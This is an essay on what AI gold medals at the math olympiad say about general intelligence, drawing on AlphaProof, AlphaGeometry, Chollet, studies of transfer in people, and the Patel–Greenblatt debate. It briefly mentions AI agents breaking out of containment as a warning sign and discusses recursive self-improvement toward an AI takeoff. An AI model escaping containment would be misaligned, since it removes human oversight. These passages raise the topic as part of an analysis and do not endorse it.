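These tests support Sanderson's answer to Patel about tree search. As reinforcement learning went on, AlphaProof needed much less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of the past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with vastly more. At OpenAI, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) had found something similar in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. They compared a system that kept training on the proofs it found with one that only searched, and the one that trained did far better with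 the same amount of computing. In both systems, the network learned something that replaced a great deal of search, and Sanderson had argued that this must also be true of Go.

The results by subject also give Patel some support. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of the combinatorics problems, where solutions often depend on a leap like the one in the windmill problem. Translation may explain part of the gap, though. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translation system correctly translated 81% of the algebra problems on its first attempt but only a third of the combinatorics problems, so AlphaProof may have had worse combinatorics problems to practise on.

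### AlphaGeometry and Wu's method

AlphaProof could not attempt olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked some of the necessary concepts, such as incircles. Google DeepMind had a separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry, which *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) had introduced. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggested additions to the diagram and a deduction engine worked out their consequences.

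The engine applied a fixed list of geometric rules repeatedly until nothing new followed. It also did algebra with angles, ratios and distances. If this did not prove the theorem, the language model added a construction, usually a new point, and the engine started again with the larger diagram. One simple example is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine cannot prove this from the triangle alone, so the language model adds the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

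The language model learned to suggest constructions without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random geometric set-ups and let the engine deduce whatever it could from them. For each conclusion, a program traced back which parts of the set-up the proof had used. When a proof needed a point that the theorem did not mention, the program treated that point as a construction the solver would have to add. This process produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which included such constructions.

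Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards. The engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-designed rules for adding points. With the language model it solved 25, almost as many as an average gold medallist. The language model could only do geometry and was tiny by the standards of general-purpose models, with 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols.

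Many of these problems soon turned out not to need a neural network. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, April 2024) tested a method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün had published in the 1970s. Wu's method gives each point coordinates and turns the known facts and the conclusion into polynomial equations. It then checks by algebra whether the conclusion's equation follows from the others.

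For example, a classical theorem states that if C lies on a circle with diameter AB, the angle at C is a right angle. With A at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (x, y), the equation of the circle is x² + y² − 1 = 0, and the lines AC and BC are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Expanding the second equation gives the first, which proves the theorem without adding a point or looking at a diagram. Olympiad problems lead to much larger polynomials, but the steps for handling them are just as fixed.

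Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues got it to solve 15, about as many as the average olympiad contestant, and 14 of these took a laptop less than five seconds each. Wu's method combined with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, but not its language model, solved 21, nearly as many as an average silver medallist. Wu's method alone solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so the two systems together solved 27.

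In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues replaced AlphaGeometry's language model with a procedure that added points at random. With a faster deduction engine, their program solved 25 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors. When they gave it simple preferences, such as for points where three or more lines meet, it solved 28. They also reported that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong.

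On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Sanderson called the geometry system a "brute force solver". That is an unfair description of AlphaGeometry, because its language model's suggestions accounted for 11 of the 25 problems it solved. But the description fits the program of Duan and colleagues quite well. A program can find the invented point, which looks like the creative part of a geometry proof, by trying many points and working out the consequences of each, and the finished proof doesn't show how the point was found.

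This evidence is limited. The 30 problems came from the three quarters of eligible geometry problems that AlphaGeometry's restricted language could express, and people had translated them by hand. Duan and colleagues also considered most of them fairly easy for olympiad geometry. Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compared olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room", and looked forward to machines that could play the "middlegames". AlphaGeometry 2, which took part in the 2024 olympiad, had a larger language and a model built on Gemini. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported that it solved 84% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. Even the larger language could not express inequalities, solid geometry or problems with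 an unspecified number of points, such as the windmill problem, which involves an arbitrary finite set of points.

The geometry results still damage Patel's argument, because they show that problems in at least one of the four olympiad subjects can be solved by programs with no general ability. Sinha and colleagues drew the related lesson that how closely a method resembles human reasoning is separate from how general it is. Wu's method proves theorems in a way no contestant would, yet in principle it also works in three or more dimensions, where methods closer to human reasoning do poorly.

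### Where the likeness fails

Even people who built provers modelled on Go players pointed out that the two tasks differ. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) notes that a theorem can involve abstraction or statements about every object of some kind, which a Go score cannot express, and that theorem proving is not a two-player game by default.

The most obvious difference between Go and proof search is the number of possible moves. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, but a Lean tactic can contain any mathematical expression, so the choices are infinite. Polu and colleagues gave this as one of two reasons why methods from board games would probably fail if applied to mathematics unchanged.

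Some steps also require an object that does not appear in the problem. Polu and Sutskever gave the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a formal language with very small steps. The proof uses the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Here A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but the goal does not determine B. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1 for B. Polu and Sutskever thought a mechanical procedure could hardly discover such a term, so they wanted a language model to suggest it.

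The same thing happens in more interesting proofs. To show that there is a prime number larger than n, one can multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and take the smallest prime factor of the result. If that prime were n or less, it would divide both the product and the product plus 1, so it would divide 1, which is impossible. The proof is easy once someone has thought of using this prime. In Lean, a single tactic introduces it, and Hubert and colleagues used that tactic to illustrate a move in AlphaProof's search.

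AlphaGeometry 2 sometimes solved a problem by adding a new point that turned out to be the same as an existing one. Suppose that lines a and b meet at X and the task is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It can be easier to introduce a new point X′ where line a meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Two different lines can meet only once, so X′ is the same point as X, and X lies on the circle.

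This difference from Go supports Patel's view that the solver has to bring in something from outside the problem. But AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, both specialised provers, introduced such objects. AlphaProof's network generated tactics as text, so it could propose any expression, and the search drew more suggestions from the network at positions it kept returning to. The need to invent objects therefore makes proving harder than Go, but it isn't a reason to think that only a general intelligence can do it.

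The other reason Polu and colleagues gave was the lack of an opponent. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. A prover has only a list of statements to prove. If they are all too hard, it finds no proofs to learn from, and it has no obvious way to generate easier statements. Polu and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of self-play was to supply problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and that people could supply these by hand. They gave their system a collection of easy and hard problems without proofs. It solved the easy ones first, trained on its solutions, and could then solve harder ones.

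AlphaProof's 80 million statements and its variants of hard problems served the same purpose. Other researchers have tried to restore something like an opponent by adding a second model, a conjecturer, that makes up theorems for the prover. Chen and Li (2026) noted in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that the conjecturer tends to produce theorems that are artificially complicated and not fundamental. They proposed a measure of how varied the theorems are and a method for choosing theorems that increases this variety. A stronger Go opponent is automatically better practice, but a prover may learn nothing useful from a harder theorem, so somebody has to decide what makes a theorem worth proving.

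For olympiad problems, people had already made that decision. Hubert and colleagues noted that such problems use a known, fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics also requires new concepts and a sense of what is interesting. The comparison with Go therefore fits the olympiad better than mathematics as a whole.

Sanderson's guess about the method was right for AlphaProof but not for the systems that first won gold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as the first competitive systems and notes that they depended heavily on formal checking. The OpenAI and Google models that won gold in 2025 worked in natural language instead. This weakens the comparison with AlphaGo but does not affect Sanderson's other claim, that the obstacles to replacing jobs lie elsewhere.

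Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a reason for this view that applies to both kinds of system. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel pointed out that models could now pursue the goal of solving hard mathematics problems and had won gold, and asked why the same approach could not extend to other domains. Sutton answered that "the math problems are different" and said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modeling the physical world. He said the empirical world "has to be learned", while mathematics is "more like standard planning". In reinforcement learning, planning means using known rules to predict the results of various actions before taking any of them.

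AlphaProof fits this description. It could use Lean to compute the exact result of any step, any number of times, without acting in the outside world. It still needed an enormous amount of practice to learn which steps were promising, but it could compute the consequences it learned from. An insurance salesman cannot work out from the terms of a policy which customers will buy it, and has to find out by dealing with them. Other paid work, such as preparing a tax return under published rules, is closer to planning, so Sutton's distinction gives Patel more reason to expect a medal-winning AI to replace the accountant than the salesman.

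## The view that no contest can mark general intelligence

Sanderson had another objection to Patel's question, which did not depend on olympiad problems resembling Go. He thought that people who ask whether something is AGI are looking for a sudden change from merely clever machines to generally intelligent ones, and he did not believe such a change exists. In 2023 he told Patel that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, already felt general in one sense, because a single training method covered a very wide range of tasks. It was also better than most people at contest mathematics, though not better than the best. A gold medal would put AI level with the best in one more domain. Sanderson did not expect a "measurable discrete step" at any point, and especially not at a mathematics tournament.

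In June 2026, after AI had won gold, Sanderson gave a further reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Olympiad problem-setters look for problems that are hard to train for, he said, but the "dirty secret" is that contestants can train for a lot of them. He added that even students have a brute-force way of attacking geometry. Patel conceded that Sanderson's 2023 answer had been "very wise and correct".

Sanderson's 2023 remark was about intelligence, and his 2026 remark was about tests. If ability grows continuously, even a perfect test would measure only how far it had grown. If contestants can train for the test, the score may not measure even that.

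### Why a score means something in a person

Psychologists judge whether an intelligence test is valid partly by whether its scores predict things people care about, such as success at school. By this standard, an olympiad medal is a valid sign of general ability if medallists tend to do well at other things. There are two reasons to expect that human medallists will.

One reason an olympiad score can be a sign of general intelligence in people is that nobody has unlimited time to practise. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that as a teenager he spent five hours a day on olympiad problems instead of his homework. At an hour and a half per problem, that is about 1,200 problems a year, and few students do as much. When two students have practised for similar lengths of time and one scores much higher, the difference probably comes from something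 else, such as how quickly they learn. The other reason is that people's mental abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on one kind of intelligence test tends to do well on the rest, and psychologists call the common factor *g*.

Neither reason applies to a machine. AlphaProof trained on Lean versions of about a million problems, which would have taken Tsimerman more than 800 years at the pace he worked as a teenager. OpenAI's 2025 model also trained on curated mathematical data, even if little of the work was specific to the olympiad. Psychologists found *g* by testing people, so only tests of AI models can show whether their abilities are correlated too.

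Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence, made the same point with a story about programming contests in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). One student wants to become the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique. Another thinks the contests are cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that AI models are like the first student, "but even more", because their developers collect every contest problem ever set, generate variations and train on all of them.

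A simple formula shows why Patel's choice is reasonable. Suppose that

score = ability + p(h),

where p(h) is the amount that h hours of practice add to the score. If two students have the same score, the one who practised less must have more ability. The formula also shows what the story leaves out. It compares students with equal scores, so it doesn't imply that heavy practice is a bad sign in itself. Tsimerman practised enormously, got a perfect score in 2004 and became one of the best mathematicians of his generation.

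Sutskever was offering an explanation, not reporting an experiment. He wanted to understand why models that did so well on hard tests had so little economic effect, and could still alternate between the same two bugs when asked to repair a program. He suspected that developers inadvertently design training around the tests because they want good results on release. Patel wondered whether a model's basic training on text might already amount to 10,000 hours of practice at everything. If so, the comparison with the heavily trained student would apply to many skills besides contest programming.

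Test conditions also affect what a score means. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl noted that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compared this to letting several students work separately and hand in only their best script, which would probably raise human scores too. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had been involved.

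### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already turned this kind of doubt into a general theory. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Four things enter into his measure:

- the scope, meaning the range of tasks under consideration;
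- the system's priors, meaning whatever knowledge its makers built in;
- its experience, meaning the practice or data it has had;
- the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the tasks differ from what the system has already met.

By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, on tasks less like the ones it has seen. With unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill without making it more intelligent.

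Chollet's example is a program that does little more than look things up. Suppose a programmer stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. During play, the program finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and makes the move listed for it. With enough entries, it will play very well and even cope with new situations that are close to stored ones, but it has learned nothing it could use in another game.

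Researchers had made a related mistake about chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, among them planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and people assumed that a program would need them too. Chollet replied that chess does involve them "in humans". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them, and neither the program nor what its builders learned was useful beyond similar board games. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet concluded that skill alone cannot demonstrate intelligence at any task, unless the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

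A medal won after massive training is therefore not enough to establish whether a system has general intelligence without an account of that training. Olympiad problems do require some generalisation, since a table of old solutions would not be enough to solve them. But developers know years in advance which four subjects will come up and what style of problem to expect. A gold medal would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence if the AI had seen a few hundred olympiad problems than if it had seen a million.

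Chollet also agreed with Sanderson that there is no threshold for general intelligence. He called it a spectrum and compared it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to be good at running, swimming and throwing, so fitness is a useful idea, but even the fittest person cannot survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

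Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. The definition also fits badly with Patel's 2023 question, which was about jobs. An employer has no reason to care how much practice an AI needed, and an AI that had trained separately for each of a thousand occupations would meet Patel's definition of AGI while scoring poorly on Chollet's measure. Chollet himself considered performance the right measure when the task is the whole goal. His argument applies when someone infers from an AI's success at the olympiad that it will succeed at work for which it has not trained.

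### Evidence from chess pupils and olympiad contestants

Psychologists call it far transfer when training for one demanding activity makes people better at others. If far transfer occurred, a heavily trained contestant would still be a promising candidate for other work. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) looked for it by combining the results of many experiments on children who had received chess lessons, music lessons or training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

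Chess players have better cognitive abilities than people who don't play, by about half a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. An average child who moved up by half of one would score higher than about 69% of children.) Chess lessons also seemed to help. Across 24 studies, which according to *Your move* had 2,788 young people in the chess groups and 2,433 in the comparison groups, pupils who had lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on cognitive and academic tests.

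Much of this gain may have had nothing to do with chess. In most of the studies the comparison group did nothing new, so the chess pupils could have done better because they were excited by a new activity or expected to improve. Only one study gave the comparison group another activity, and the advantage there was 0.10. The advantages from music and memory training also shrank when the comparison group had another activity, from 0.25 to 0.03 for music and from 0.18 to 0.05 for memory. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations with either type of comparison group. Sala and Gobet concluded that chess lessons don't reliably make children smarter, and that smarter children are more likely to take up chess and excel at it.

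In people, then, a high score is informative mainly because of who earns it. AI developers instead choose the task first and then train a system until it succeeds. The experiments cannot show how far training transfers in a neural network, which learns differently from a child, but they remove one reason to assume that it must transfer.

*Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial that found equally narrow effects within olympiad mathematics. The trial randomly assigned 620 gifted students from 44 countries to either an 18-week online course in combinatorics or equivalent materials to study alone. The course raised final exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and by an estimated 0.66 among students who stayed fully engaged. Among the 39 students who later competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, those assigned to the course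 did better on the combinatorics problems but no better on the other topics. With so few contestants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on algebra or geometry. It does support Sanderson's remark that students can train for the olympiad, even in combinatorics, which he called the wild card.

Olympiad scores nonetheless predict careers in mathematics well. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000, about 22% of whom earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country, after adjusting for the year, each additional point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists with doctorates in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral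 programmes, although this ratio is uncertain because so few people win one.

Points on the third and sixth problems, usually the hardest, predicted later success more strongly than points on the others. Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants just above and below the medal cutoffs. In 2000, for example, contestants with 30 points got gold and those with 29 got silver, though they performed almost equally well. The medals themselves seemed to have no additional effect on later careers, though the estimates were imprecise. The score seems to predict success because it reflects something about the student, but Agarwal and Gaule left open how much of this is innate and how much comes from practice.

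Nearly all of this success was in mathematics, the subject of the test. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) matched olympiad contestants with the winners of 126 scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than contestants from the physics or informatics olympiads won in any field. So the mathematical olympiad predicts achievement in other sciences to some extent, at least in people who go on to study them.

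When Buzzard arrived at Cambridge with his gold medal, he could not, by his own account, help the research mathematicians there, but he later became a professor of mathematics. The medal was a good sign of what he would be able to learn, but it did not show that he had already learned it. The contest also misses some people with that ability, such as Riehl, who did not make the American team and became a professor as well.

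Tsimerman disagrees with those who see little connection between contests and research. He told Quanta Magazine that competitions taught him the skill that has mattered most in his work, staying with a problem for hours while almost certainly stuck. His account is a reason to think that contests help build this skill, rather than only selecting people who already have it. But he responded to a failure at the olympiad by practising five hours a day, so he may already have been unusually persistent.

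### Whether sceptics are moving the goalposts

People who believe that no contest can mark general intelligence never have to admit that AI has passed one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained in September of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name something AI can't do and say they will change their minds when it can. Once it can, they say that nobody ever doubted it, and name something else. Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted two things as warning signs, AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize Problems. He was writing a week after news that one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, had been solved with crucial contributions from both people and AI. He imagined sending the recent news back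 twenty years and concluded that he would have called it the beginning of an AI takeoff, so he thought he was bound by that answer now.

The record since the 2025 medals partly supports his complaint. Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called it "pure fantasy" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. Daniel Litt, in a July 2025 comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". AI proved it 16 months later. Litt had added that the remaining obstacles might fall soon, and neither he nor Marcus had promised to change his mind about general intelligence if he was wrong. But anyone who now says some further achievement is far away is less credible.

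Patel agreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that IMO gold had not been AGI, then suggested inventing new mathematical concepts as the next test and admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost". Sanderson is less open to this criticism, because he said in 2023, before any AI had won gold, that a medal would not mark AGI. Complaints like Aaronson's are decades old, and one writer whom Chollet quotes remarked that anyone who beat the world chess champion would be regarded as very bright. Chollet thought this confused the intelligence of the researchers, who had worked out how to build a chess program, with that of the program. His answer justifies not being impressed by a skill in itself, but it does not excuse someone who chose the test, said what passing it would mean, and changed the meaning afterwards.

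Aaronson's argument is also stronger when it concerns many results together. Developers may have trained a system for one contest, but success at many different tasks, including some nobody prepared it for, is harder to dismiss in that way. Sanderson can accept this and still believe that progress is gradual, because continuous growth in ability would show up as a long series of passed tests.

Litt told Epoch AI that people often judge a problem's difficulty after seeing the proof, and that doing this with AI leads to moving goalposts, because any solution can look easy once it exists. The obvious remedy is to say in advance what each result would mean. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did this before the 2025 contest by setting out which results would be informative and which would only generate hype. Afterwards, Epoch AI judged that the gold medals had shown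 little progress, and blamed bad luck. Five problems were already within AI's reach and the sixth was far beyond it, so the contest could not reveal an improvement in between.

Sanderson did something similar for the Riemann hypothesis in June 2026, five months before AI proved it. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a proof connecting two known fields would suit what models were already good at, and would be little evidence of how well they could do office work. But if the proof required a major new theory, he said, he would be surprised if the same intelligence did not spread to the rest of the economy.

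Announcing a test in advance lets developers train for it, so Chollet's objection applies again. Organizers can avoid this by publicly committing to the scoring and its interpretation while keeping the tasks secret. The olympiad keeps its problems secret until the day, but developers know its subjects in advance. To meet Chollet's objection, a contest would also have to conceal what kind of task it would set.

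## The view that mathematics comes first because answers can be checked

By June 2026 Patel agreed with Sanderson that olympiad gold had been one more benchmark, and he wanted to know why AI had progressed so much faster in mathematics than in other work. The usual explanation is that a person or a program can check the answers. Patel accepted this but said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people neglect another reason, which he called "grindability". A model can practise mathematics thousands of times from the same starting point, which it can't do with most real-world tasks. He offered this as a naive theory from someone outside the AI companies.

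Six months earlier, Patel had taken the industry's reliance on training on tasks with checkable answers as a sign that human-like AI was not close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that companies were training models separately to navigate a web browser and to build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, as people do.

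### Why repetition matters

Patel's clearest example is programming. Developers can put a software project into a container, which is a sealed copy of the program and everything it needs to run, and start hundreds of identical copies. A model tries to add the same feature in each one, and automatic tests show whether the feature works. The attempts, called rollouts, differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, but the project is the same every time, so a difference in the result must come from what the model did.

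Suppose a model tries to repair the same bug 1,000 times and succeeds 20 times. If each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.02. One common training method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so a success gets a credit of 0.98 and a failure gets −0.02. Suppose also that in 100 of the attempts, the model ran the program's tests before it changed anything.

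| What the model did | Rollouts | Successes | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests first | 100 | 15 | 15 × 0.98 − 85 × 0.02 = 13 |
| Did not | 900 | 5 | 5 × 0.98 − 895 × 0.02 = −13 |

After training on these credits, the model will run the tests first more often, even if nobody told it that this was a good idea. Patel said the difference between the rollout that succeeded and the one that failed "is the thing that worked". That is too simple for any single pair, because two rollouts usually differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant. Over a thousand rollouts, the irrelevant differences tend to cancel out.

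The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result, and it gets much harder when attempts start from different places. If the 100 rollouts in the example had happened to involve easier bugs, running the tests would have received credit for successes that happened because the bugs were easier.

People need far fewer attempts. Patel said AI needs so many because researchers have not solved sample efficiency, the problem of learning a lot from little experience. Sanderson quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this kind of training to "sucking supervision through a straw". A rollout may involve hours of work, but the model gets only one verdict at the end, and training applies that verdict to every step.

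### Computer use and other work

Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model works through websites and programs designed for people. The results are easy to check, such as whether a package is on its way or an event is booked, but Patel observed that progress had been slow. If checking were all that mattered, AI should have improved at computer use about as fast as at mathematics.

He blamed the difficulty of repeating a task. If a developer sent a thousand copies of a model through the same Amazon checkout, the shop's bot detectors would soon block them. Stock and prices also change, so a later attempt may not start under the same conditions as an earlier one. Developers can avoid both problems by building imitation websites for practice, but Patel pointed out that cloning every site takes a lot of work.

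Starting a business is even harder to practise. The founder learns whether it succeeded only after months or years, and can't go back and try a different product with the same customers. Patel's other example was trading in the markets for a day. The profit is easy to calculate, but a trader can't repeat the day with another strategy to find out whether the profit came from the strategy or the market. A program can replay recorded prices, but they don't show how other traders would have reacted to a large order.

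| Task | Is the result easy to check? | Can a model repeat it from the same start? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an olympiad problem | Yes, for an expert or a proof checker | Yes |
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, if there are good tests | Yes |
| Ordering from a website | Yes | Only on an imitation site |
| Writing an essay | No | Yes |
| Starting a business | Only after a long time | No |

Sanderson's comparison with Go worked as well as it did because a model can repeat both a game of Go and an olympiad problem from the same start and get a clear result. In Patel's revised view, a gold medal mainly shows that the olympiad suited the way companies train AI.

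Computer use is only one case, though, and it differs from mathematics in other ways. For example, a model has to interpret screens designed for human eyes, which could slow it down even with unlimited practice. The order in which abilities arrived is somewhat better evidence. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, observed that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world, although the companies were training for both. Snider called the order a coincidence. Patel's theory offers a reason for it, and also implies that the order could change quickly wherever someone builds a good enough imitation of the work.

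### Whether Lean made the difference

Patel doubted that Lean, which checks every step of a proof, mattered much by 2026, though people also credit it for AI's progress in mathematics. He thought a checkable outcome and plenty of repetition were more important. His example was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture about it, and the reasoning OpenAI released, or at least a rewritten version of it, contained no Lean. Sanderson agreed that Google DeepMind's switch from Lean to natural language at the olympiad supported this view.

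The released reasoning shows how the model worked on one problem but not how it had learned to reason, so Lean could still have played a part in training. The olympiad systems are better evidence for Patel's view, because they scored higher after the switch to prose.

Sanderson replied that Lean might matter more for what comes next. A person still had to read and confirm the unit distance result, and that requirement limits how far an AI can explore alone. AlphaZero could play Go against itself for as long as its developers paid for the computing, because the rules determined who won each game. Sanderson imagined an AI whose only instruction was to keep extending Lean's library, Mathlib. It could make up its own definitions and conjectures, and its developers could leave it running for ten years and then see what it had found. He did not think this was possible with mathematics written in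 natural language.

Much of the new library might be worthless, as might many of the theorems that conjecturers make up for provers, so Sanderson suggested that a supervising model would have to judge which directions were useful. Patel noted that the AI would then have a reliable check on each step but no outcome to aim for. This fits poorly with his own theory, in which the AI learns mostly from the outcome.

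Lean also saves readers' time. Sanderson cited the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's worry about AI systems that produce papers in prose every day. Even if 99 in 100 were correct, a mathematician would not know which one to distrust, and finding its error could be hard work. A formal proof can be checked much faster. For example, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was published as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. Lean may have contributed little to training, as Patel says, and still be valuable, as Sanderson says, for checking results that nobody could read in full.

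### From mathematics to AI research

Neither Lean nor a panel of experts can quickly check whether a new idea will prove fruitful. Patel and Sanderson discussed Évariste Galois, who worked on equations of the fifth degree around 1830. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that no general formula solves them. Galois studied the symmetries behind the equations, and other mathematicians later developed his approach into group theory, which physicists eventually used to predict quarks. But the academy rejected his papers, and decades passed after his death before mathematicians gave the theory something like its modern form. A reward for solving open problems would have gone to Abel. Patel estimated that the "verification loop" for group theory lasted a hundred years.

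In August 2026 Patel still thought that this would hold back AI research too. He debated the question with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. They discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on the debate, summarised Patel's position as the belief that AI learns a task only from many checkable examples of it.

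Greenblatt argued that much AI research is suited to practice by AI models. Developers can ask a model to train a very small language model on eight chips, let it change anything about the method, and reward it for reaching a fixed accuracy sooner. They can repeat the task from the same starting point as often as they can afford, and can set similar tasks that involve training models to generate images or play video games.

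Greenblatt thought such tasks were in some ways better for training than mathematics, because partial progress is visible. A nearly correct proof attempt may look no better than a hopeless one. If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a theorem, every attempt scores 0, which is also the average, so no attempt earns credit and the model learns nothing. But if the goal is to halve the training time of a small model, an attempt that cuts it by a tenth scores higher than one that cuts nothing, even though both miss the goal. Greenblatt added that improvements in machine learning usually combine. Two changes that each cut training time by 20% would together cut it by 36%, if they did not interfere.

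Patel objected that some of the most useful ideas in AI were more like theory. He cited scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more computing and data, and help developers decide how large to make it. An AI would have to think of investigating this, design the experiments and wait much longer for the benefit than in a small speed test. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that people can explain scaling laws quickly. He was more worried about judgement in very large experiments, which he considered the hardest part of AI research to check because developers get only a few tries.

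By November, Patel had largely come to agree with Greenblatt. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also argued that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and often care about a conjecture because of the theory it might inspire, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Grinding through thousands of such changes would therefore be much more valuable than doing the same with random conjectures.

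His example was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already identified its main component, a mechanism called attention. If so, a persistent AI that knew the literature might find other ideas by combining parts that are already known. But Litt's warning about judging proofs in hindsight also applies here, and the example doesn't show how many unsuccessful combinations looked equally promising in 2015.

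In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still regarded GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence, which can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". It was also much better at nearly everything than GPT-3, from 2020. Patel expected AI systems with a disproportionate talent for AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there had been between those two models. These systems could still be narrow at the start of that year, but the models they built by the end would be general in the way people are, and would soon surpass people. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

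Patel therefore no longer takes success in mathematics as a sign of the abilities other jobs require. He thinks it shows what training can achieve in a suitable field, and that AI development happens to be another such field.

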